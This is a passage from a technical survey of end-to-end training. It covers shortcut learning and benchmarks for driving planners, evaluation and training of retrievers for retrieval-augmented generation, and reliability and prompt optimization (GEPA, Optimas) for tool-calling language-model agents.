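| Speed raised by half | 3.20 m | 3.08% | 45.5 |

Some sensitivity to speed is correct, since a slower car covers less ground. With blank images, VAD could no longer detect anything, yet its average distance from the human path grew by only 9 centimeters, which is harder to defend. The collision rate rose by more than half, though, so the images still had some value.

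Researchers have tried several remedies. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) describes ChauffeurNet, which randomly hides the vehicle's past motion during training, and RAD, which learns by trial and error in reconstructed 3D scenes. *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status* (2025) presents a system that processes the scene and the vehicle's motion in separate branches to keep the planner from bypassing the scene. However, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (November 2026) still describes such shortcuts as an open challenge.

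### NAVSIM and Bench2Drive

Two benchmarks from 2024 were designed to make shortcuts less rewarding. The first, *NAVSIM* (2024), uses real recordings but no longer scores a plan by its distance from the human path. The planner sees the scene once and commits to a four-second path. A simple simulator then moves the vehicle along it while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is

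no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × safe distance + 2 × comfort) / 12

Each term runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually report the result out of 100. A safe and comfortable plan that makes 80% of the possible progress scores 92, and a plan that hits another car scores 0 if the planner is at fault.

NAVSIM also leaves out easy scenes. On the full dataset, a rule that kept the car's speed and heading constant scored 79, against 91 for human drivers. The designers removed scenes where this rule scored above 80 and those where the human scored below 80. The rule's score then fell to 22, and the human score rose to 95.

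A second version adds scores for lane keeping, driving direction and traffic lights. It also retests the planner on artificial camera views from positions near where the vehicle might have ended up. *CausalDrive* (2026) warns that researchers have used two variants of this version's scoring code, one of which omitted a correction based on the human driver's behavior, so scores from different papers may not be comparable.

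Bench2Drive is fully closed-loop. It runs in CARLA, a driving simulator built on a game engine, and the planner receives new images after every step. According to *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), the benchmark has 220 routes of about 150 meters each. They cover 44 kinds of situation, such as a vehicle cutting in on a highway. *AdaWM* (2025) explains that short routes allow a more detailed assessment than CARLA's older routes of 7 to 10 kilometers, which few systems could finish without errors.

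In *Driving on Memory* (2026), Löwens, Funke and Condurache of Bosch compared recent systems on both benchmarks and tested whether a planner needs information about current traffic. They took DrivoR, one of the best camera-based planners on NAVSIM, and replaced its live images with stored features from earlier drives at the same place. These features show the road layout and perhaps how busy the place usually is, but not which cars are there now.

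| System | NAVSIM v1 | NAVSIM v2, hard scenes | Bench2Drive driving score | Bench2Drive success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | – | 45.8 | 16.4% |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | – | 83.0 | 60.0% |
| SimLingo | – | – | 85.9 | 66.8% |
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 46.7 | 61.0 | 30.5% |
| DrivoR with memories, no live images | 91.1 | 45.0 | 34.7 | 9.5% |
| DrivoR with neither | 72.9 | 28.3 | 11.6 | 2.4% |

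On NAVSIM, DrivoR's score fell by less than three points when it could not see the traffic. Löwens and colleagues explain that the vehicle's initial speed and acceleration often show what the human driver had already started to do, and that a cautious plan is unlikely to hit anything within four seconds. On Bench2Drive, every route starts from a standstill and lasts much longer, so the same change nearly halved the driving score.

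DrivoR is unlikely to have simply memorized the test locations. The camera-based version's score on Pittsburgh scenes rose slightly, from 39.0 to 42.7, after Pittsburgh was removed from the training data.

Another simulator, RealEngine, offers safety tests that insert artificial road users into real scenes. In these tests, DrivoR scored 53.8 with cameras, 28.1 with memories of the usual road and 39.2 with neither, so the memories lowered its score when something unexpected appeared.

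Scores have risen since then, but they still depend heavily on the test. In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) report a planner that scored 92.3 on the standard scenes of NAVSIM v2, where human drivers score 97.9. Another of their planners scored 91.9 on those scenes but only 35.8 on the hard ones. A rule-based planner given the true positions of all objects scored 56.6 on the hard scenes, so even perfect perception leaves much of the difficulty in place.

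A better training objective may also fail if the network can't use it. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) stopped training UniAD to imitate the human driver's speed and trained it to score its options on several criteria instead. On a small set of development routes, the driving score fell from 45.1 to 40.5. UniAD's planner compressed the scene into a single query, which left too little information to score the options on each criterion. A new planning module with separate queries for the criteria raised the score to 59.4.

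### Readable outputs and separate safety checks

Planners have become less dependent on detection and forecasting labels. *PARA-Drive* (2024) found that a planner could work from the overhead features alone if auxiliary tasks had helped train those features. *End-to-End Autonomous Driving without Costly Modularization and 3D Manual Annotation* (2024) described a planner trained without hand-labeled 3D boxes. Its collision rate at three seconds was 0.43%, against 0.71% for UniAD, though on the same kind of open-loop test.

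Zhang and colleagues show that features from vision foundation models, which are large image networks pretrained on other data, can replace perception labels. They trained planners to match some of these models' internal features. With labels, the choice among five foundation models hardly mattered, and an older planner called TransFuser gained 5.2 to 5.7 points on NAVSIM v2. Without labels, the gain ranged from 3.8 to 6.5 points. The best score was nearly the same in both cases, so the labels mainly helped when the foundation model was a poor choice. Matching a randomly initialized network lowered the score, which suggests that the gain came from the pretrained features.

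If labels no longer raise the best scores, the main reasons to keep readable outputs are safety and diagnosis. Hu, Yang and colleagues gave these reasons in 2023, when they called direct planning from sensor data "inadequate in safety guarantee and interpretability". Later designs differ in how much they keep:

- UniAD outputs boxes, a map, forecasts and predicted occupancy.
- DrivoR has no need for boxes when it plans. It proposes 64 paths and scores each for collisions, staying on the road, progress and comfort.
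- *AutoE2E* (2026), a design for driver assistance and robotaxis, plans directly from camera features and navigation data. Its one auxiliary output is a reconstruction of the route.

Some systems explain their decisions in words. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* says it is unclear whether language improves driving through better causal reasoning or by adding another shortcut. A fluent explanation may therefore not give the real reason a car braked.

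A separate safety check can also cause harm if it covers only one danger. Li and colleagues tested UniAD with and without the step that pushes its planned path away from occupied areas. The step lowered the collision rate from 0.62% to 0.51%, but it raised road-edge crossings from 1.72% to 7.83% because it did not account for the road's edges.

### What regulators have found so far

Investigations of vehicles on public roads have so far revealed little about how the software fails. In October 2025, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began a preliminary evaluation of 2.88 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving, which a human driver must supervise. According to Xinhua's *US to Investigate Nearly 2.9 Million "Full Self-Driving" Teslas*, the agency was reviewing 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six cases, a car entered an intersection on a red light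 and hit another vehicle. Owners also complained that the system misread traffic lights or didn't stop fully for them. A witness couldn't tell whether the software failed to detect the light or detected it but planned badly.

Several fatal crashes followed in 2026. TechSpot's *NHTSA opens new Tesla crash probe after Model 3 slams into home* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an investigation after a Tesla Model 3 hit a house and killed a resident. The driver told deputies that an automated driving assistance system was in use. Lambert (2026) describes another death in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, and Hill and Parkinson (2026) identify three more fatal crashes in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*. A system can be engaged without causing a crash, and redactions in the federal records make it hard for outsiders to judge whether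 it did.

Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, in Austin on September 3, 2026. On the same day, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into the data Tesla used to certify that the vehicle meets federal safety standards (*Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). In October, NHTSA began to review a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. Its notice, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026), lists three videos as evidence and no crashes. Neither notice reports findings or describes how Tesla trained the software, so they provide no evidence for or against end-to-end training.

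### Errors between modules and faults inside the network

Supporters of joint training argue that it removes errors at the boundaries between modules. The best numerical evidence is the UniAD ablation that kept the tasks the same but let the modules pass information to the planner. The collision rate fell from 0.941% to 0.430%, although the avoidance step may account for some of the drop.

Hu, Yang and colleagues also show how information can reach the planner even when the tracker misses it. In one scene, the tracker missed a fast car approaching an intersection and a stationary car waiting nearby. A modular planner that received only boxes would have had no information about either car. UniAD's planner also receives the overhead features, and its attention map, which shows the areas it weighted most, was strong around both cars. This is a single, hand-picked scene, and a strong attention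 map doesn't prove that the cars affected the planned path.

These results are also weaker evidence about driving than they appear, because they come from the open-loop test on which Ego-MLP did so well. None of the experiments above makes a fair comparison, which would train the same modules on the same labels, both separately and jointly, and have both versions drive in closed loop.

The evidence that faults become harder to locate is stronger. With blank camera images, VAD's detection score fell to zero while its planning error hardly changed, so a team that monitored only the planning error could have missed a complete failure of perception. An investigator could make the opposite mistake with the two cars that UniAD's tracker missed. The log would contain no box for either car, so the investigator might blame the tracker for a bad path even if the planner had registered both cars through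 the overhead features.

Investigators of the Tempe crash could trace each wrong label to the wrong forecast it produced, because the forecaster relied on those labels. In a jointly trained network, the boxes may be only a side output that the planner doesn't have to use. A direct connection that bypasses the boxes lets the planner recover from a missed detection, but it also makes the log an unreliable account of the planner's decision.

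Standard scores can miss faults in a driving network trained end to end, so its developers have to change its inputs and see whether its planned path changes. Blanking the cameras, altering the speed reading and inserting a car into the scene have all exposed such faults. These tests require access to the working system, which outside investigators may not have.

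## Document search for a language model

Many question-answering systems search a collection of documents and paste the best matches into a language model's input, so that the model can use facts missing from its training data. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The search component, or retriever, is the upstream model, and the language model uses the retrieved documents to write an answer.

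Most recent retrievers convert the query and every passage into lists of numbers, known as embeddings, and return the passages whose embeddings are most similar to the query's. Developers usually train them on queries paired with a relevant passage, d⁺, using

loss = −log [ e^sim(q, d⁺) / Σ e^sim(q, d) ]

Here sim is the similarity between a query q and a passage, and the sum covers the relevant passage d⁺ and a set of other passages. The loss falls as the similarity between q and d⁺ rises relative to the similarity between q and the other passages. It doesn't depend on what the language model writes after reading the passages.

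The usual metrics have the same limitation. As in object detection, precision is the share of returned documents that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant documents returned. Reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. The most common metric for a whole ranking is normalized discounted cumulative gain (nDCG), which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) defines as

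nDCG = DCG / (DCG of the ideal ranking), with DCG = Σ relᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

where relᵢ is the relevance grade of the document in position i. A relevant document counts fully in first place, 63% in second and 50% in third.

### A better ranking with a worse answer

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant how many weeks of parental leave staff can take. The answer is 20, and only the current policy counts as relevant.

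| Position | Ranking 1 | Ranking 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current policy (20 weeks) | Canteen menu |
| 2 | 2019 policy (12 weeks) | Current policy (20 weeks) |
| 3 | Policy for contractors (4 weeks) | Parking rules |
| nDCG | 1 | 0.63 |

Ranking 1 has a perfect score, but it gives the language model three plausible numbers, and the model may answer 12. Ranking 2 contains only one number that could be the answer. Grading documents by topic would make the metric more misleading. If the current policy were graded 2 and the other two policies were graded 1, ranking 1 would keep its perfect score and ranking 2 would fall to 0.40.

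Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, measured how much irrelevant passages harm a language model's answers. They told models to abstain when a passage didn't contain the answer, then showed them one irrelevant passage at a time. They defined a passage's distracting effect as the probability that a model answers anyway. They then gave six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower when the irrelevant passages had a distracting effect above 80% than when it was below 20%, although both cases get the same score on every conventional metric. The accuracy of a model with 70 billion parameters fell from 90.3% to 83.5%, a larger drop than for a model with 4 billion, so size alone doesn't solve the problem.

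### Relevance scores as predictors of answer quality

In *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Salemi and Zamani (2024) made an early measurement of how well search scores predict answer quality. They trained T5-small, a language model with only 60 million parameters, to answer questions from 50 retrieved passages, then used Kendall's tau to compare the search score for each question with the quality of the answer. Kendall's tau is the share of question pairs that the two scores put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.36 means that the scores put 68% of pairs in the same order.

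The table gives the tau for nDCG with a keyword search method, BM25, under four definitions of relevance.

| What makes a passage relevant | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It contains the answer | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.37 | – |
| Human labels | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| A small language model labels it relevant | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| It produces a good answer on its own (eRAG) | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.40 |

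The task in FEVER is to judge whether claims are true, so its passages don't contain the answer as such. When passages counted as relevant if they contained the answer, tau was between 0.22 and 0.41 across all metrics and two retrievers. The human labels may have performed poorly because they apply to whole Wikipedia articles, and Salemi and Zamani counted every passage of a labeled article as relevant.

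eRAG evaluates document search by giving the language model one passage at a time and using the quality of each answer as that passage's label. A metric such as nDCG then combines the labels into a score. This takes less computation than answering from the full list because a transformer's computation grows with the square of its input length. By that rule, 50 short inputs take a fiftieth as much computation as one input 50 times as long. However, the labels don't reflect how passages work together, and the score's correlation with the quality of answers from the full list fell as the number of passages grew.

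Trappolini and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about eRAG. They drew ten sets of five passages for each question and tested how well each metric ranked the sets by the correctness of the answers they produced. Rank correlations ranged from 0.24 to 0.75 for nDCG but only from −0.13 to 0.44 for eRAG. Much of the disagreement probably comes from how each paper defined success. Salemi and Zamani counted any correct answer, while Trappolini and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if a relevant passage was present. That rule guarantees some correlation with relevance and puts eRAG at a disadvantage, because eRAG can give full credit to an irrelevant passage. Trappolini and colleagues also scored eRAG's answers by word overlap, which they describe as a weak measure of quality.

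Their own metric, UDCG, gives each passage a utility, which is the probability that the model answers from that passage alone. The utility is positive for a relevant passage and negative for an irrelevant one. Before a final rescaling that doesn't change the order, the score is

average positive utility + ⅓ × average negative utility

with both averages taken over all the passages. In the parental leave example, suppose the model would answer with a probability of 0.9 from the current or the 2019 policy, 0.6 from the contractors' policy, and 0.05 from the menu or the parking rules. Ranking 1 scores 0.9/3 − ⅓ × 1.5/3 = 0.13, and ranking 2 scores 0.29, which reverses the order given by nDCG.

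Penalizing distractors contributed less to UDCG's success than this example might suggest. For the largest model on Natural Questions, precision correlated with accuracy at 0.59. Grading relevant passages by utility raised the correlation to 0.64, and adding the penalty raised it to 0.67. The utilities were more useful for choosing passages. When Trappolini and colleagues picked the best five of 25 passages by utility instead of relevance, the largest model's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%. Its correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, because it mostly replaced wrong guesses with abstentions.

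### Evidence that better search leads to better answers

Search quality can matter even when it correlates only weakly with answer quality across individual questions. A model can answer an easy question from memory despite poor documents and fail on a hard one despite good documents. Averaging over many questions removes much of this noise, so comparisons between whole search systems give a clearer result.

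*Is Relevance Propagated from Retriever to Generator in RAG?* (Tian, Ganguly and Macdonald, 2025) measured how much retrieved passages improved Llama 3 8B's answers over those it gave without any. For individual questions, nDCG had only a small positive correlation with the improvement, and the correlation shrank with more passages. But the better of two rankers usually led to better answers. On 6,980 queries, two passages from a neural ranker, MonoT5, improved the answer score by 9.2%, compared with 4.1% for BM25. With 15 passages, the improvements were 9.2% and 7.2%. Tian and colleagues scored each answer by its similarity to documents that people had judged relevant, so an answer could score higher by resembling a relevant passage without being correct.

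*Predicting Retrieval Utility and Answer Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) used known answers instead. Three rankers each supplied two passages per question to the same language model. The average F1 score, which measures overlap with the known answer, was 0.33, 0.40 or 0.48 depending on the ranker. Changing only the ranker therefore raised the score by up to 45%.

For longer answers, the retriever also has to find different facts. In *Beyond Relevance* (2026), Samuel, Yates and colleagues tested 15 search systems on 19 requests for reports based on news articles. Human assessors had listed the facts a good report should contain, and the researchers measured the share of these facts that each report covered with a supporting citation. They compared ordinary nDCG with a version that gives less credit for repeating a fact found higher in the ranking.

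| How the language model uses search | Relevance, single requests | Fact coverage, single requests | Relevance, system averages | Fact coverage, system averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | 0.14 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| Three queries | −0.01 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Ten queries | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| Repeated searches to fill gaps | −0.02 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.29 |

All the figures are correlations with the share of facts in the report. The relevance averages come from the benchmark's separate document-search task. With 15 systems, an average-level correlation below about 0.5 could easily be due to chance.

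Fact coverage was a much better predictor than relevance for a single request, but the two did about equally well for choosing a search system to run one query. The one-query pipeline covered 45% of the facts with the weakest search system and 61% with the best. When the model searched repeatedly, the choice of system had little clear effect, probably because the model could write new queries to make up for poor results. On a second benchmark with short questions, relevance predicted coverage nearly as well as the fact-based metric did, since one good document often answers a short question.

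*Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (Levy, Shlomov and Choshen, 2026) reports a correlation of −0.01 between nDCG, a measure of search ranking quality, and faithfulness across matched pipeline designs. Faithfulness is the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. The result shows that a team can't use one of these scores in place of the other. Better search could still make answers more accurate, because faithfulness doesn't measure accuracy. For example, an assistant that answers "12 weeks" from an outdated 2019 policy is perfectly faithful but wrong.

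The same study found that improvements to the search itself don't simply add up. Three changes that each raised nDCG should have raised it by 47% together, but a pipeline with all three gained only 17%. Levy and colleagues think the changes partly overlapped, since reordering the results already filters out some passages that another change would have removed. The best design also depended on the size of the collection. One pipeline did best with 5,000 and 15,000 documents, but another did best from 25,000 documents and was 13.7% better at 200,000. These comparisons used at most 93 search queries, so small differences between designs are uncertain.

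### Missing some of the nearest neighbors

Comparing a query with every embedding in a large collection is slow, so most systems use approximate search, which can miss some of the closest passages. Engineers usually tune it for recall, which here means the share of the closest passages that the search finds, whether or not they are relevant.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, tested whether missing some of the nearest passages affects a language model's answers. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the ten nearest passages for each question, then replaced up to six of them with the next-nearest passages, starting from the eleventh. This lowered recall from 1.0 to as low as 0.4. A language model graded the answers out of 10.

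| Dataset | Range of average grades as recall fell to 0.4 |
|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 8.66–8.73 |
| SciFact | 8.80–8.92 |
| NFCorpus | 8.71–8.83 |

On these datasets, a 60% loss of recall changed the average grade by about 0.1 at most. Missing a passage does no harm if its replacement leads to the same answer. The replacements here were nearly as close to the query as the missed passages, and probably often contained similar information.

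Requiring high recall can take a lot of computation. In separate speed tests, Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis compared a recall target with a target based on how close the returned items were to the query. For one common search method, reaching 0.95 on recall took on average nine times as many distance calculations as reaching 0.95 on closeness.

The result depends on how the misses occur. The researchers created the misses by always substituting the next-best passages, from collections of fewer than 80,000 passages. A real search that misses the only passage with the answer, or returns something much further away, could do more damage. The test also always left four of the ten nearest passages in place, so it doesn't show how well the model would do without any documents.

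### Training on the language model's success

A team can also use the language model to train the retriever. Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, did this without changing the language model, which they treated as a black box. They split 800,000 pieces of text in half, using the first half as the query and the second as the text to predict. Training then repeated these steps:

1. The retriever finds 20 passages and converts their similarities to the query into probabilities.
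2. The language model reads each passage with the query and calculates the probability of the true second half.
3. A second set of probabilities ranks the passages by how much they help with that prediction.
4. Gradient descent moves the retriever's probabilities toward the language model's.

Both sets of probabilities come from a softmax, which divides each score by a temperature, takes the exponential and scales the results to add up to 1. The softmax provides a usable gradient, as does the soft selection used to train the call scheduler.

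In the parental leave example, suppose the retriever gives the current policy a similarity of 0.70 and the 2019 policy 0.75. With Shi and colleagues' temperature of 0.1, the policies' retrieval probabilities are 38% and 62%. If the language model gives the true answer a probability of 0.6 with the current policy as input and 0.4 with the 2019 policy, the targets are 88% and 12%. Training therefore raises the current policy's similarity relative to that of the 2019 policy.

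Shi and colleagues trained a retriever using one version of GPT-3, and it improved text prediction for all eight GPT-2 and GPT-3 models they tested. Adding an ordinary retriever improved prediction by 4.7% on average, and the trained one improved it by 7.7%. Training the retriever helped less with answering questions. On Natural Questions, the Codex model scored 40.6% without search, 44.7% with the ordinary retriever and 45.5% with the trained one, so most of the improvement came from having documents at all.

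Later work applies the idea to search agents, language models that run several searches and read the results of each before writing the next query. According to *SAGE* (2026), collecting examples of good search sequences is expensive, so in 2025 researchers began training the agents by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for matching the known final answer. This teaches the agent to search better but leaves the retriever unchanged.

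In *Agentic-R*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) alternate between training a retriever and training the agent that uses it. For each query the agent writes, they collect 20 candidate passages and let the agent continue from each one to a final answer. A large language model also grades each passage's relevance to the query from 0 to 100. They rank the passages first by whether the final answer was correct and then by relevance. The top passage becomes the positive training example if it led to a correct answer and has a relevance of at least 60. Otherwise, they discard the query. The improved retriever then helps train a better agent, whose queries supply new training data. A third round brought no further improvement.

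The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, averaged over seven datasets. E5 is a general-purpose retriever and the starting point for Agentic-R.

| Retriever | Agent trained with Agentic-R | R1-Searcher | SimpleDeepSearcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | 41.7 | 41.7 | 37.2 |
| REPLUG | 41.8 | 40.8 | 37.7 |
| Agentic-R | 45.0 | 43.6 | 39.4 |

Training on both relevance grades and the correctness of the final answer seems to work better than training on either alone. After one round, the full method scored 42.3%, compared with 41.1% without the correctness signal and 40.6% without the relevance grades. The half-point difference between the last two scores may be noise. Mixing prediction and decision losses also helped in most of Jeon and colleagues' tests.

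A reward given only at the end doesn't show which of several searches helped. *OASES* (2026) evaluates what the agent could answer after each search and rewards the searches that improved the result. Agents that choose among search and other tools have the same problem.

### Dependence on one model and answers from memory

A retriever trained on one language model's success may suit another less well. Agentic-R's advantage over E5 was 3.3 points with its own agent and 2.0 and 2.3 points with the other two agents, so it kept well over half of its advantage. With R1-Searcher, REPLUG's retriever did slightly worse than E5, mainly on questions that require combining several facts. The retrievers may also differ in their starting networks and training data, so the training signal may not be the cause. A team that replaces its language model should still repeat the comparison with an ordinary retriever.

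A more basic problem is that a model that already knows the answer may get it right whatever passage it reads, in which case eRAG labels every passage as useful. REPLUG's training can even make the retriever worse. Suppose the model gives the true answer a probability of 0.95 with either of two passages, only one of which contains the answer. The training target is then 50% for each passage, which pushes the retriever to score the two equally. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear when the model relies on retrieved text and when it relies on memory.

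Researchers have several partial remedies. Tian and colleagues subtract the score the model gets without documents, so a passage gets no credit for an answer the model would have given anyway. Agentic-R's minimum relevance grade stops an unrelated passage from becoming a positive example. Trappolini and colleagues tell the model to abstain unless the passage contains the answer, and *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols* (2026) instructs its search agent to answer only from its search results. A model may fail to follow such instructions, though, and a correct answer doesn't show whether it followed them.

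Relevant documents also let users check an answer. *LLatrieval* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) measured both whether answers were correct and whether the cited documents supported them. On ASQA, a set of questions that need several short answers, replacing keyword search with an embedding retriever raised correctness from 51.7 to 55.9 and citation quality from 45.7 to 57.5. On another dataset, QAMPARI, neither score changed much. Training a retriever only for answer correctness would not have rewarded the better citations on ASQA, although they were the larger improvement.

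## Language-model agents that call several tools

A language model can often use other tools besides document search. An airline's customer-service agent, for example, may also look up bookings, change flights and issue refunds. Each tool is an ordinary program with a name, a description and a list of the arguments it needs.

Suppose a customer asks to move a flight to Tuesday. The model selects the booking-lookup tool and fills in the reservation number. The surrounding software runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. The model then reads the fare rules, searches for Tuesday flights, and calls the tool that changes the booking. Each step depends on earlier outputs, so if the model enters the wrong reservation number at the start, it can carry out every later step correctly and still change another customer's flight.

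### Ten steps at 95% accuracy

If a task takes ten steps and each independently has a 95% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. To complete 95% of such tasks, the agent would need a 99.5% chance of success at each step.

The result changes if the errors are related. With each step still 95% accurate, the agent completes 95% of tasks if all the errors fall in the same 5% of tasks, but only 50% if no task contains more than one error. If the errors are independent, an agent that notices and repairs half of them completes about 78% of tasks.

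In practice, an agent's failures cluster on particular tasks. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tested agents on τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark in which another language model plays the customer. GPT-5 completed 79% of its runs on retail tasks. If each of its four attempts at a task had succeeded independently with that probability, it would have succeeded in all four on 39% of tasks, but it did so on 58%.

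Errors also differ in cost. Suppose nine of the ten steps are lookups, where an error costs $1, and the last is a refund, where an error costs $200. An agent that errs 5% of the time at every step loses an average of $10.45 per task. A second agent errs on 5.5% of lookups and 0.5% of refunds. It has the same average accuracy and almost the same chance of a run without errors, but it loses only about $1.50 per task.

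### Function-calling scores and completed tasks

The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) is a common benchmark of component skills. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) explains that it measures how often models get tool names and arguments right, whereas τ-bench also requires the agent to gather information in conversation and follow company policy. BFCL now also includes longer tasks. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), a model can score near the maximum on BFCL's simpler categories and still fail the ones that take several turns. The benchmark ACEBench gives credit for a turn only if every call in it is correct. If each turn had three independent calls and the model got each call right 90% of the time, it would get credit for 73% of turns.

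When there are too many tools to list in the prompt, a retriever has to shortlist them. *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* (2025) measured the effect on ToolBench, a set of tool-use tasks. In one part of the benchmark, GPT-3.5, now an old model, passed 50.6% of the tasks with tools from a standard retriever and 62.0% with tools chosen by annotators. Better retrieval could raise the pass rate by about 11 points, but the model failed more than a third of the tasks even with the right tools available.

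In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured whether each call in a run was valid. A valid call uses an existing tool, has arguments of the right type and refers only to things that exist at that point, so a refund to the wrong customer can still be valid. On 164 airline and retail tasks from τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench, the best of four methods with GPT-5.4 made no invalid calls in 95% of its runs, but none of the four completed more than 51% of the tasks.

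### Tuning a pipeline without gradients

A team that wants to train the whole pipeline on its final result can't send a gradient through a booking database. It can still change something, run the pipeline again and keep the change if the final score rises. This is end-to-end training by trial and error, and there are several ways to choose what to change:

- DSPy, a programming framework, divides a pipeline into modules. Its optimizer MIPROv2 searches for the combination of instructions and worked examples that gives the best final score.
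- TextGrad uses written feedback in place of a gradient. A language model criticizes the pipeline's output, and the criticism guides changes to the prompts that produced it.
- Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets credit for how far its score is above the group's average.

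GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same credit. If four attempts score 1, 1, 0 and 0, every step of the two successful attempts gets positive credit, including any wrong tool call that the agent later corrected.

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, leaves the weights alone and rewrites prompts. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, start with a pipeline that has simple prompts and split the training tasks into a feedback set and a selection set. After scoring the original pipeline on each selection task, GEPA repeats these steps:

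1. Choose one of the versions of the pipeline found so far.
2. Choose one module, taking the modules in turn.
3. Run the pipeline on a few feedback tasks. Record what the module received and produced, the final scores, and any written feedback, such as an error message from a compiler.
4. Give this record and the module's current prompt to a language model, which works out what went wrong and writes a new prompt.
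5. Run the changed pipeline on the same tasks. If its average score is higher, keep it and score it on every selection task. Otherwise, discard it.

When the allowed number of runs is used up, GEPA returns the version with the highest average on the selection tasks.

The choice in step 1 depends on more than the average. Suppose GEPA has four versions and four selection tasks.

| Version | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
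|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.55 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.48 |

GEPA keeps only versions that have the best score on at least one task, which rules out the original. It also drops C, because A does at least as well on every task. A leads or ties on three tasks and B on two, so GEPA chooses A with 60% probability and B with 40%. An optimizer that always chose A might never learn what B does right on task 4.

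In one pipeline, a module wrote a second search query after reading a summary of the first results. Its original prompt only named the inputs and the output. GEPA's version tells the module to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary covers a small parish but the question concerns the whole region, the module should search for the region.

The table gives average scores over six tasks, including multi-document questions, mathematics and following precise instructions.

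| Method | Qwen3 8B | GPT-4.1 Mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompts | 45.23 | 53.03 |
| GRPO | 48.91 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 47.84 | 58.67 |
| TextGrad | – | 59.14 |
| GEPA | 54.85 | 65.22 |
| GEPA with merging | 52.40 | 66.36 |

GEPA used an average of about 3,900 runs per task with Qwen3 8B, compared with 24,000 for GRPO. GEPA used most of its runs only to score prompt versions on the selection tasks. GRPO scored higher on one of the six tasks, the AIME 2025 mathematics problems, with 38% against 32%, a difference of about two problems out of 30.

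Agrawal and colleagues tested the selection rule by replacing it with two others. Across four tasks with Qwen3 8B, the full method raised the average score by 12.4 points. Always choosing the version with the best average raised it by 6.1 points, and keeping a pool of the top four raised it by 5.1. The selection rule therefore accounts for about half of the gain.

The merging option combines modules from versions that developed separately. It helped GPT-4.1 Mini slightly but hurt Qwen3 8B, whose score for following instructions fell from 38.6 to 28.2, below the 36.9 it had with the original prompts. Agrawal and colleagues think they merged at the wrong time for Qwen3 8B because they used the same settings for both models.

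Prompts tuned on Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, about three-quarters of the gain from tuning them on GPT-4.1 Mini itself.

### Assigning credit to components

GEPA goes through the modules in turn, without identifying which one caused a failure. Identifying the cause can be difficult. If an agent looks up the wrong booking and also misreads the fare rules, the task still fails when only one mistake is corrected, so an engineer who tests one correction at a time might conclude that neither mistake mattered.

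Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, give each component its own reward, which they train to agree with the final score. To collect data for one component, they run the pipeline up to that point and sample two possible outputs. They then run the rest of the pipeline several times from each output and compare the average final scores. The component's reward function r learns from such pairs by minimizing

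loss = −log σ(r(better output) − r(worse output))

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If one search query leads to an average final score of 0.6 and another to 0.3, the first is the better output. A reward function that gives them 0.2 and 0.5 has the order wrong, and its loss is 0.85. With the two rewards swapped, the loss is 0.55.

Optimas then improves one component at a time, using a method suited to that component. It ranks candidate prompts by average reward, trains model weights by reinforcement learning, and samples settings such as the choice of model. It keeps a change only if the final score rises on a small validation set. A change in one component can make the other components' rewards out of date, so Optimas also collects a few new pairs and updates the reward functions.

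| Task | Unoptimized | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
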